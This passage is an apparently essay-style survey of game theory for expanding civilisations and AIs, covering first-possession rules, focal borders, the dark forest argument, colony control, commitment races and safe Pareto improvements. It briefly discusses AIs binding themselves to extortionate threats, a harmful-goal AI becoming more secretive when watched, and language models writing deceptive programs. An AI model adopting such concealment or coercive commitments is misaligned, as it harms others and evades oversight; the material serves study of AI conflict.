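If A and B cannot tell their positions apart, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is for each to fight with probability 2/3, and each then expects about 0.67. They do better if both follow a rule of first possession, under which an expander fights if it arrived first and gives way otherwise. A latecomer leaves because it gets 0 by leaving and expects −1 from fighting. The first arrival gets 4 because it is ready to fight. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each expects 2, and neither can gain by breaking the rule.

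Respecting possession is a best response only when losing a fight does more damage than the galaxy is worth. If the loser suffered damage of only 2, a latecomer would expect a payoff of 1 from fighting, so it would fight.

The opposite rule, under which the first arrival leaves as soon as a second appears, is also a Nash equilibrium in this game. The payoffs don't favour the first arrival, but they would if defenders had an advantage. Settlers who have had time to build defences are harder to remove, so a latecomer has more to lose by fighting them.

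It may not always be clear who arrived first. Suppose A reaches one end of a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and B reaches the other end 50,000 years later. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which arrival came first, because light could not have travelled between the two events in time. A and B could avoid the dispute by applying the rule to each star instead of to the whole galaxy.

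People can settle on a border even when it has nothing to do with possession or strength. *Territorial Gestalt in the Strategy of Conflicts* describes an experiment in which players sent troops across a two-dimensional board to expand their territory. The fighting didn't die down, even after they had played for a long time. The experimenters then added a boundary between two colours on the board. It didn't affect anyone's payoff, but players began to defend their own side, fought fewer battles and settled their conflicts exactly along the line.

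The boundary worked as a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Human players have similar eyesight and a long shared history of drawing lines on maps. Two civilisations that evolved separately might not notice the same features, but they would share physics and geometry. The surface where their frontiers would meet is an obvious candidate, since both could calculate it from their starting points, starting dates and speeds.

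Toft also warns that human territorial instincts reflect the costs and benefits of our evolutionary past, and that people will fight for land with little material value. A well-designed AI might lack these instincts and compromise more easily. But it might also give no weight to how long a border has existed.

A focal point cannot keep a border stable if the border lies outside the bargaining range. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning all ten regions in a war, and fighting would do it damage worth two regions. A then expects a net 7 regions from war, so it will not accept a line through the middle that gives it only 5, however clearly that line stands out.

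## Could fear of others' reactions make holding back optimal?

A border still lets A and B fill every region on their own sides, but fear of attack could make it optimal to leave some unclaimed. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, expects any advanced civilisation to want both resources and its own survival. These convergent goals conflict if claiming a region makes an attack more likely. The attack might come from neighbours who combine against the expander, from a stranger who notices it, or from its own colonies.

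### Neighbours who combine against the largest

Suppose A holds four regions, B and C hold three each, and three more are empty and only A can reach them. The side with more regions wins any war, equal sides cannot defeat each other, and a war destroys the equivalent of 5.5 regions. If A were alone, it would claim all three empty regions and hold seven.

With B and C there, A can safely claim only one empty region. B and C could then combine their six regions to beat A's five, but the destruction would leave them with 2.75 each, less than the three they each have now. They attack only if A starts to settle a sixth region. Once that settlement had grown, they could no longer defeat A, and A could claim a seventh region and conquer them both. B and C would rather have 2.75 regions each than nothing, so A stops at five and leaves two regions empty. Neither B nor C can leave the fighting to the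 other, because three regions cannot beat five.

B and C attack because of what A could do next, not because they want the sixth region. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, make this kind of foresight their critical assumption. In their model, national leaders want both resources and their countries' survival, and they consider what later conflicts a war or an alliance would lead to before joining it. They derive conditions under which no country's existence is in danger, and conditions under which no country even risks losing resources.

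A balance of power may not require leaders to have a separate concern for survival. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) models states that only maximise resources, which also determine their strength, with nobody to enforce agreements. It shows that a balance of power can still keep every state independent in at least one idealised world. The result proves that greed and stability are compatible, but it doesn't show how often they occur together.

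Holding less is not always safer. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies "pillage games", in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one, always succeeding and losing nothing. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Suppose A holds 6 of 12 regions, and B and C hold 3 each. A is strong enough to rob B, but it would then hold 9 regions and could rob C too. C therefore sides with B, and neither side can rob the other because each holds 6 regions. If A held only 5 regions and the others held 3.5 each, B and C could rob A and end up with 6 each. An expander that stopped at 5 regions to seem harmless would therefore lose everything. Unlike in the first example, war destroys nothing here, so B and C have no reason to tolerate a weaker neighbour.

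Other rules for measuring power lead to different results. In Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, the coalition with more members is stronger, and wealth only breaks ties. B and C together could then rob A however much it held, so extra regions would not protect A from them.

Fear of a shift in power can also leave resources badly used. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of land that would produce more under other owners. The present owners might agree to hand it over for compensation, but without the land they may be too weak to make anyone pay, so they block the transfer. Similarly, B might refuse to let A develop a region that B can hardly use.

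Coalitions are essential to these results. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society without them. Everyone has a fixed and publicly known rank, and anyone can take anything from someone weaker without using up resources. The strongest agent takes the bundle it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

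Each agent in the jungle can consume only a limited amount, which leaves something for the others. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest would take everything without that limit. An expander whose payoff adds up over regions has no such limit. Expansion also cannot alarm anyone in the jungle, because strength never changes and the weak cannot join forces. For the strongest agent, the jungle is therefore much like the regional model.

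Real neighbours would have to notice A's growth in time to stop it. Suppose a new settlement takes 10,000 years to add to A's strength. Within that time, light from the settlement has to reach B, and B's ships have to reach A. If the ships travel at 90% of the speed of light, B must be within about 4,700 light years. B and C would also need to know in advance when to attack, since messages between them could take longer to arrive than the light from A. Neighbours in one galaxy might manage this, but galaxies are usually millions of light years apart.

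The attackers must also be able to win. If defenders had such a strong advantage that they could hold out against twice their own strength, B and C could not punish A for claiming all three empty regions. But they would also have less reason to try, because A would need more than 12 regions to conquer them both.

If these conditions hold, A acquires less. It might still grow later if B and C grew too, in which case restraint would only mean keeping pace with them. A would also have a reason to hide its sixth settlement until B and C could no longer do anything about it.

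### The dark forest

A may not know who its neighbours are. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) is based on this uncertainty, and compares the universe to a forest full of silent, armed hunters who shoot anyone they find. According to a summary quoted in Mind Matters (2021), the argument assumes that civilisations keep growing while resources stay finite, and that none can be sure whether another is benevolent, which the novel calls a "chain of suspicion". It also assumes that a weak civilisation may suddenly become dangerous through a "technological explosion".

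The argument can be modelled as a game in which B has noticed A, but A has not yet noticed B. Survival is worth 10 to B. If A attacks whatever it finds, B gets 0 by waiting. B can instead strike first, which uses up 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the strike fails, A destroys B. Striking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. If h is the probability that A would attack, waiting is worth 10(1 − h), so B does better by striking if h is above 0.15.

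The value of h depends partly on fear. Suppose one civilisation in ten is hostile by nature and the rest prefer peace. If B expects the peaceful ones to wait, h is 0.1 and B waits too. If B expects them to strike out of fear, h is 1 and B strikes. Both patterns are equilibria. Peaceful civilisations might therefore destroy each other only because each expects the others to strike, which is known as a *Hobbesian trap*.

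Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue in *A Game of Stars* (2018) that first contact could lead to such a trap because the two sides could not reassure each other. They draw on a theory that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. Someone can therefore learn an unknown language by living among its speakers, but not by exchanging signals that take years to arrive. Without communication, fear pushes both sides towards the *risk-dominant* strategy, which in a symmetrical game of this kind is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy.

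In the example, B might think the peaceful civilisations are equally likely to wait or strike. Then h is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Waiting is worth 4.5, less than striking, so B strikes. If strikes succeeded only 40% of the time, striking would be worth 3.5 and B would do better to wait. The trap is therefore much more dangerous when offence is strong. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that interstellar contact is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading information about another civilisation's location would be dangerous. They also warn that concluding we should strike first might be premature.

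Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others we had not seen. Since none of them has attacked us, some mechanism may be preventing attacks. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think the other unlikely to strike, and they would avoid the trap. For that to happen in the example, this evidence would have to bring h below 0.15.

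Jebari and Asker leave the mechanism open, and there are other possible explanations for our survival. Perhaps nobody has noticed us, or a strike is already on its way. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any society able to harm us almost certainly knows there is life here, because Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of it for hundreds of millions of years. But a frightened civilisation might ignore microbes and attack only when it saw advanced technology, which on Earth is very recent.

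### Witnesses to a first strike

A civilisation that strikes first also has to consider who might see it. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined 16 analyses of whether to strike first and found that ten assume a complete, known list of players. Dam instead assumes that no agent can ever be sure it has found everyone nearby. An unseen agent might attack the striker, help it, or destroy the target first.

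In one of Dam's examples, an agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible and knows that its neighbour will keep attacking it. Over three steps, it can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so without witnesses it should strike. Dam finds that this conclusion holds whatever an unseen witness would do, as long as the probability that the witness intervenes is below 44.5%. Above that, the agent could reasonably prefer to do nothing if, for example, it believed that the witness would punish a strike and protect a victim.

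The threshold is lower when the future is longer, because a witness's response has more time to make a difference. It falls to 39.8% with six later steps and to 3.9% with 200. A striker has less to fear from distant witnesses, so distance raises the threshold. With six later steps, it rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if the nearest witness cannot respond before the fifth of those steps.

An agent may still do better to strike when there are witnesses. The thresholds are for the least favourable beliefs about witnesses, so an agent with a definite view of how they would behave might strike even when intervention was more likely. Witnesses can also make a strike safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker. A strong attacker then expects the weak one to attack the striker first, and uses its only attack elsewhere. The striker can expect to be present at the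 start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing. Dam says the results are not a recommendation for any course of action.

*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, by Navarro and Pereau, analyses games from Liu's novels. According to Dam's summary, in one game many civilisations want a newly discovered planet destroyed, but each would rather another civilisation attacked it. If an attack uses up a tenth of what its success is worth, the chance that at least one civilisation attacks approaches 90% as their number grows. Having many observers therefore gives a planet little protection if they all want it destroyed.

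### Hide, or expand quietly?

If strangers might strike, A has to decide how visibly to expand. Visible expansion could easily look like an attack. According to an article on the website Centauri Dreams, a one-tonne probe travelling at 5% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 27 million tonnes of TNT. Observers might not be able to tell that it was harmless until it slowed down.

Faster craft give even less warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel travelling so close to the speed of light that a year's journey takes less than an hour on board. Its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. The paper argues that this danger gives civilisations a strong motive to hide, or to send out "berserker" probes that destroy potential enemies.

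Suppose A would hold ten regions by expanding visibly and only two by hiding at home. If observers would destroy A with probability q once they saw it expand, visible expansion is worth 10(1 − q) regions on average, so hiding is better only if q is above 0.8. If a strike could destroy only half of A's ten regions, visible expansion would be worth at least five and hiding would never be better. Staying at home therefore makes sense only if A expects that an attack is very likely and would destroy nearly everything it has.

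A third option is to expand in ways that are hard to see. If A could hold seven regions undetected, perhaps by leaving most of their fuel unburned, this would always be better than staying at home, and better than visible expansion whenever q was above 0.3. So fear of discovery mainly favours quieter acquisition, and how much A gives up depends on how much it can do unseen.

Concealment may not work, though. Dam assumes that anything able to do harm takes up space and gives off some heat, so others can detect it in principle. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak says that hiding from a more advanced civilisation may require methods the hider lacks. A commenter in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* adds that hostile expanders would not wait for a message before striking and would reach silent civilisations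 anyway.

Response time also favours the expander. If an observer is 1,000 light years away, its strike will arrive at least 2,000 years after A begins to spread. If A spreads at a tenth of the speed of light without long stops, its frontier will be 200 light years from home by then. In our part of the galaxy, a sphere of that radius contains more than 100,000 stars. The dark forest argument is therefore strongest for a civilisation that still lives around one star and has enemies close by, and much weaker for one that has already dispersed.

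*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests using the uncertainty as a deterrent. If civilisations mostly stayed silent, an AI with harmful goals could never be sure that nobody was watching, so it might behave less recklessly. This "reverse dark forest" would restrain the AI only if it thought the watchers were close and strong enough to stop it. The AI might also respond by becoming more secretive.

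### Colonies that become rivals

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that an expander in an otherwise empty universe could still create its own rivals. He expects humanity to develop a strong world government that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo all of this. They might let their populations explode, adopt values that people at home would hate, or outcompete home industries. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

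Strict control would be difficult because colonies would have to wait years for approval from home. Giving colonists an equal part in government would slow everyone's decisions. A single lasting failure would be enough to start an uncontrolled expansion. If each colony had a 0.1% chance per century of breaking away, the chance that at least one did so in a given century would be about 1% with ten colonies and 63% with 1,000. Hanson concludes that a government that valued its regulations might ban interstellar colonies beyond some manageable limit.

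In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he adds that the colonists' strange and powerful descendants might return to fight for control of Earth. He thinks a permanent world government that blocks expansion is the biggest remaining obstacle to humanity's spread, and that this would probably still be true if AIs came to dominate society. He sounds less confident in *Two Types of Future Filters*, where he finds it hard to imagine a ban lasting as long as the civilisation.

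Others defend a ban on its merits. Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020) reviews a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that colonising space and exploiting its resources carry more risk than reward and that humanity should give them up.

A government could also allow colonies only close enough for it to put down a revolt. Suppose a rebellious colony needs 300 years to become too strong to defeat, and the government's ships travel at half the speed of light. News from a colony 100 light years away takes 100 years to arrive and the ships take another 200, so that is the farthest colony the government can control. It might expand this limit slowly as its ships improved. The government must also be able to defeat a colony that is defending itself. If defenders have a large advantage, the home planet has less to fear from its colonies but also less power over them. Changing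 values would then be the main reason for a ban.

This reason is weaker for an AI that can copy its goals exactly and correct any errors. Such an AI might send machines that gather resources but cannot change their goals or act independently, and so lose little by expanding. Hanson considers the human equivalent, expeditions that remain under Earth's control forever, and thinks it would be extremely hard to achieve. Colonies are no danger to the home planet if they are so distant that the expansion of space prevents them from ever returning, although their founders may still care what becomes of them.

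A ban also looks worse if other civilisations are expanding. Suppose the home system is worth 10 to a government and colonies would add 5, but there is a probability r that the colonies will rebel and take everything. Expansion is worth 15(1 − r), so a ban is better if r is above one third. Now suppose there is also an even chance that an outside expander will arrive and conquer the home system unless it has colonies to help defend it. The ban is then worth only 5, and is better only if r is above two thirds. Hanson accepts that a civilisation that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it met one that had expanded. He thinks its government might ignore the danger because it could be a billion years away, but an AI that gave the distant future as much weight as the present would have to take it into account.

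## What happens when expanders commit themselves before they meet?

A government that lets its colonies go has to plan in advance for meeting rivals, because orders from home may arrive too late or never. It could let the colonists decide what to do, or it could build a fixed policy into its probes, such as always fighting for certain regions, and hope that rivals give way once they learn of it.

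### Chicken in the middle of the row

Suppose A holds regions 1 to 4, B holds regions 7 to 10, and both are about to reach regions 5 and 6. Each can *claim* both regions or *yield*. If both yield, each takes the nearer region. If only one yields, the other takes both. If both claim, they fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of three regions. The table gives A's payoff, followed by B's.

| | B yields | B claims |
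|---|---|---|
| A yields | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| A claims | 6, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is a version of Chicken. A does best by claiming if B yields and yielding if B claims. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one side claims, and a third in which each claims with probability 1/2. In the third, they fight a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 4.5.

Now suppose A irreversibly commits to claiming, and B learns of this before choosing. B gets 4 by yielding and 3 by claiming, so it yields and A gets 6. Like Schelling's house buyer, A gains by giving up an option, but only because B knows A has given it up.

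If B also binds itself before learning what A has done, they fight and get 3 each. This can happen even if neither is foolish. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B has bound itself to claim, and suppose that two expanders without commitments would settle on the middle border. Binding itself is worth 6(1 − p) + 3p = 6 − 3p to A, and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − p) + 4p = 5 − p, so A does better by binding itself if p is below one half. If A and B each think the other is 30% likely to have bound itself, both bind themselves and go to war. Binding is less attractive if war is more destructive. For example, if war left both sides with nothing, A would bind itself only if p was below one fifth.

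### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this incentive could become a race. It considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face those options. Such an agent is a "bully" because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It is also a "coward" because it gives in to credible threats when resisting would have worse consequences. B is a coward in this sense when it yields to A's claim, even though A created the situation to exploit B.

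Victims often refuse to give in to threats because they are concerned about their reputation. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so it may be worth resisting today. But reputation matters less if the threat is severe enough, or if nobody else will hear how the victim responded.

The race is to move first in Kokotajlo's sense, which depends on how much each agent has learned or worked out about the other by the time it decides, not on when it decides. Suppose B began expanding long before A but has not settled its policy towards rivals. If B works out that civilisations like A nearly always bind themselves to claim, B has a reason to yield, and A has moved first in this sense even if it has not yet made any commitment.

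Learning more can therefore be a disadvantage. If A expects B to study its rivals before deciding, A has a reason to bind itself, since B will find out and yield, getting only 4. If A knows that B has bound itself to claim without looking, A yields and B gets 6. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned about one another before committing, but each can gain by committing early, when it knows less. Kokotajlo worries that even very capable agents might make commitments before they have thought them through.

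Even commitments meant as protection can clash. In one of his examples, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than you would get under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. Suppose A values every region equally, B's utility is the square root of the number of regions it holds, and a war would leave both with nothing. Out of ten regions, the Nash solution gives A about 6.7 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 6.2. If A insists on the first and B on the second, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight over about half a region.

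One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could alter its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and could find it easier to convince others that it had done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

### What distance adds

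In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done, and both may lock in the demand during that time. Instant verification would reduce this risk, because the second AI would always know what the first had done.

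Computers on Earth might learn of each other's commitments after only a short delay. But if A and B start one billion light years apart, A must decide without knowing anything B has done in the past billion years, and B will not learn of A's decision for another billion. If B makes a commitment on its home planet during those two billion years, neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

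Fast expanders would nearly always be in this position if they fixed their policies at launch, because their probes arrive so soon after the light from their departure. Unless B launched in the short interval between the arrival of A's light and the arrival of A's probes, it would either have launched without knowing about A or lost its chance to expand.

A still has a reason to commit when B is far away, because B's colonists may learn of the commitment in time to yield. Suppose both sides launch at the same moment, travel at 90% of the speed of light and broadcast their policies. Ignoring the expansion of space, the frontiers meet after about 560 million years, and B's leading colonists hear A's broadcast about 30 million years before that. If they are free to choose, they yield and A gets 6. If B has built the opposite claim into its probes, the colonists can't yield, so the warning makes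 no difference.

### Conditional commitments

A commitment can depend on what the other side does. This helps most when both sides want the same outcome but neither trusts the other to stick to it, as in the earlier example where two expanders both travel fast although both would do better travelling slowly. Game theorists call this a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Drawing on earlier work, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no unconditional promise by one side leads to cooperation in such a game. If A promises to travel slowly whatever B does, B travels fast and gets 4.8 instead of 4.5. But cooperation can be stable if each side promises to cooperate only if the other does.

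*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalises this idea. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses an action. The two expanders could each submit a program that travels slowly if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise travels fast. If A submits anything else, B's program travels fast and A gets at most 4. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so slow travel is an equilibrium.

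Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because a friendly program that differs by one character is treated as hostile. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that judges the other by its behaviour. With a small probability, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because each simulation has some chance of ending the chain. If that chance is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this kind in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* because such programs respond identically to any two programs that behave the same way.

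None of this settles a game of Chicken, because A and B still have to agree on a division. Each side can guarantee itself 4 by yielding, and programs that read each other can support any division that gives both sides at least that much. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), distinguishes collective action problems, in which everyone prefers the same alternative, from bargaining problems like this one, in which they prefer different ones. Conditional commitments solve the first kind much better than the second. If A expects B's program to give way to any program that always claims, A will submit one that always claims. B may expect the same of A and submit one too, and then they will fight even though each program can read the other perfectly.

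Readable code does not ensure honesty either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another remedy is to have everyone record their commitments in a shared register, where each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period. Until then, its maker can withdraw it. Whoever registers later can base its final decision on the earlier one's, but not the other way round.

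Suppose A registers a claim to regions 5 and 6, and B registers the same claim a day later, before hearing of A's. During the waiting period, both discover the clash. B can now withdraw if A's claim stands. A knows this, so it keeps its claim, and B withdraws. A ends up with six regions and B with four. Each still has a reason to register first, but they avoid the war.

The fixed order matters because if A alone promised to drop its claim whenever B made an incompatible one, B could exploit the promise by claiming everything in the middle. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason AIs might prefer commitments they cannot revoke.

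Two home planets a billion light years apart could not use such a register, because the waiting period would have to last at least a billion years for each to hear of the other's claim, and the frontiers in the earlier example meet after 560 million. A and B would also have to agree on which claim came first, which relativity leaves open for events so far apart. They could settle this with a shared measure of time, perhaps the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A more serious problem is that each would have to trust the register and make no binding commitments elsewhere. Colonies facing each other across a border have a better chance of setting one up, because messages between them may take only years.

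### Making failure less destructive

Even if A and B cannot agree on who should yield, both would benefit from a less destructive way to settle a clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would have used. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing which of two games Alice and Bob will play. If every outcome of the first game is better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the second, this person can choose the first without predicting how Alice and Bob will play.

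*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program starts with a default strategy. If both programs are willing to renegotiate and their defaults lead to a wasteful outcome, each lists the better outcomes it would accept. They choose an outcome that appears on both lists, or use their defaults if the lists have none in common.

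Under certain assumptions, players who use such programs can expect at least as much as their least preferred efficient outcome would give them. In the Chicken game, the efficient outcomes give A between 4 and 6, so A can expect at least 4, and the same is true of B. If both claim, they might agree to keep four regions each and leave regions 5 and 6 empty, instead of fighting and getting 3 each. A loses no bargaining power by accepting this fallback, because it gives B no more than B would get by yielding.

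But the fallback may encourage both sides to claim. Without the fallback, B yields if it learns that A will claim, because 4 is better than 3. With it, B gets 4 against a claiming A whether it yields or claims, and if A is flexible, B gets 6 by claiming instead of 5. B therefore has nothing to lose by always claiming. If A reasons the same way, both end up with 4, although a border in the middle would have given them 5 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the method can leave an agent with little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. It thinks a conditional fallback would solve this, but has not yet confirmed it.

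The guarantee also depends on what the players know and believe. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player can read the other's program exactly, that both know all the payoffs, and that they submit their programs at the same time. Each must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center wants to relax these assumptions or understand them better. In particular, an agent may have to prove that it would have made the same demands if no fallback had existed.

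Its agenda also discusses *surrogate goals*. Suppose A fears that B will threaten to burn region 4. A could arrange to give in to threats against a worthless asteroid just as readily as to threats against region 4. If burning the asteroid uses fewer of B's resources, B will threaten the asteroid instead. B gains as much as before if A gives in, and if A refuses, only the asteroid burns. But surrogate goals may work only if A adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. It plans to test current models for such mistakes.

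Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players replace the real conflict with a "token game" of harmless moves. The players first commit to dividing resources according to its result. To preserve the players' incentives, the token game must have the same strategic structure as the original. This is hard to arrange in Chicken, where every outcome except war gives the two players the same combined payoff. Payments between them therefore cannot make an outcome better for both, and the token game cannot improve on the original.

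An outside party can solve this. If A and B both claim in the token game, they divide all ten regions peacefully, but each keeps only the 3 that a war would have left it. The other 4 go to an outsider, C, which bought the right to them in advance. If A and B each claim with probability 1/2, both claim a quarter of the time, so the right is worth 1 to C. A and B split that payment, which raises what each can expect from 4.5 to 5. This requires A and B to make binding commitments together before they play, and C to be able to pay them and collect what they owe. Expanders that have never been in contact cannot meet these conditions.

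### Would a superintelligence solve the problem anyway?

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have little trouble with commitment races. According to the post, agents don't have to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at its rival's commitment before making its own. It can then demand about half of what is at stake and commit to a measured punishment if its rival demands too much.

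In the post's example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each cuts the other back to 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both finish with 47%, so the small overlap does little damage. Larger overlaps do much more. If both demand 60%, each finishes with 20%, which is two regions in the row of ten and worse than the war in the Chicken game.

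The post's author later found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that committed itself without knowing about the exception. The exception helps the agent when it meets such a rival, and it cannot have encouraged the rival to be stubborn, because the rival did not know about it. But if many agents add the exception, being stubborn without looking becomes beneficial.

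Another common answer is to make fair demands and resist unfair ones just often enough that the other side doesn't benefit from making them. In the Chicken game, if B has bound itself to claim, A could fight with a probability slightly above one third. B's expected payoff is then just under 5, less than it would have got by accepting the middle border. A gets about 3.7 on average instead of the 4 it would get by always yielding, but it no longer rewards claims.

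DiGiovanni objects that A cannot count on B to respond to this policy. A chose its policy without waiting to see B's so that B could not exploit it, and B may have done the same. B might even have bound itself to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. The policy therefore avoids war reliably only if almost all powerful agents adopt compatible versions of it. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this, because agents may have to commit before they are very capable and may have different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. Even if general competence leads every civilisation to the same physics, it may not lead them to the same bargaining policy, because the best policy depends on the other bargainers.

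Following the policy that a wiser version of oneself would have chosen before learning about the rival doesn't solve the problem either. It protects an agent from careless commitments, but if both sides ignore what they learn about each other, they are again choosing at the same time in a game of Chicken. Gambles that looked worthwhile to each beforehand can still lead to a war that both regret.

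DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. The disagreement is therefore more about whether intelligence alone rules out war than about whether war is likely. The arguments on both sides are theoretical, but the reply seems stronger on the first question, because two equally intelligent expanders can still start with different ideas of a fair border.

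### Which commitments lead to more acquisition?

A third policy for the middle regions is to defend a border between 5 and 6. A takes region 5, fights for it if necessary, and never enters region 6. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, and assumes that if B is still flexible, it learns A's policy in time.

| A's policy | B is flexible | B has the same policy as A | B has bound itself to claim both regions |
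|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Claim both regions | 6, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defend the middle border | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

Committing to claim both regions gains territory only if the other side has not made the same commitment. Both sides can commit to defending the border without conflict, and A's commitment to do so removes B's reason to commit to claiming both regions. If B would otherwise make that larger claim, A's commitment to defend the border gains A 1 relative to staying flexible when B learns of it before committing, and loses A 1 when B has already committed. Defending the border is then better than staying flexible if B is more likely than not to learn of the policy in time.

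Expanders can use conditional commitments to agree on restraint as well as borders. A could leave region 5 empty for as long as B leaves region 6 empty, and each could limit its speed for as long as the other does. Such promises require each side to notice when the other breaks them, which is easier along a border than across a billion light years.

Other commitments encourage an expander to take more than it would alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that the most common way to commit is to do something hard to reverse. For an expander, that could mean settling and fortifying a region. Suppose region 5 is barren, so holding it adds nothing to A's payoff, but claiming it uses up 0.1. Without B, A would leave it alone. But if a fortress there would persuade B to give up region 6, which is worth 0.9 to A after subtracting the resources used to claim it, A gains 0.8 by taking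 both.

Settling a star is also less likely to cause an accidental war than announcing a claim to it from a distance. A latecomer can see on arrival that the star is occupied, so the two sides are less likely to commit themselves to the same star without knowing it. This favours borders based on possession, but it also rewards whoever settles empty regions first.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. The ability to make credible commitments can support extortion as well as peace treaties. Rival civilisations have no shared court to enforce a treaty. A could send B a copy of its code, but B would still have to check that A's colonies were running it. B could learn more by inspecting things that A cannot easily change, such as fixed defences, or probes without enough fuel to cross the border.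 B could also watch how thousands of A's colonies behaved towards their neighbours.

A can make an aggressive commitment just as tangible, for example by building weapons that fire automatically at anyone who enters region 6. Flexible colonists would see the weapons and stay away. But if B had already built its claim to region 6 into its probes, the probes would keep coming.

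## Can agents who never meet give each other reason to hold back?

A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival might learn of it. An expander that no other civilisation can reach therefore faces the single-agent problem again, unless it cares about what happens beyond its reach or its choices have some bearing on what distant agents do. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere meets the first condition, and some decision theorists think many agents meet the second.

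### Cooperating without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must choose, without contacting one another, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Defecting therefore leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do. Yet each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

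Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of you in the same situation. They will choose whatever you choose, so you are in effect deciding between $38 and $5. If they are only similar to you, your choice is still evidence about theirs, and it is stronger evidence the more closely their reasoning resembles yours.

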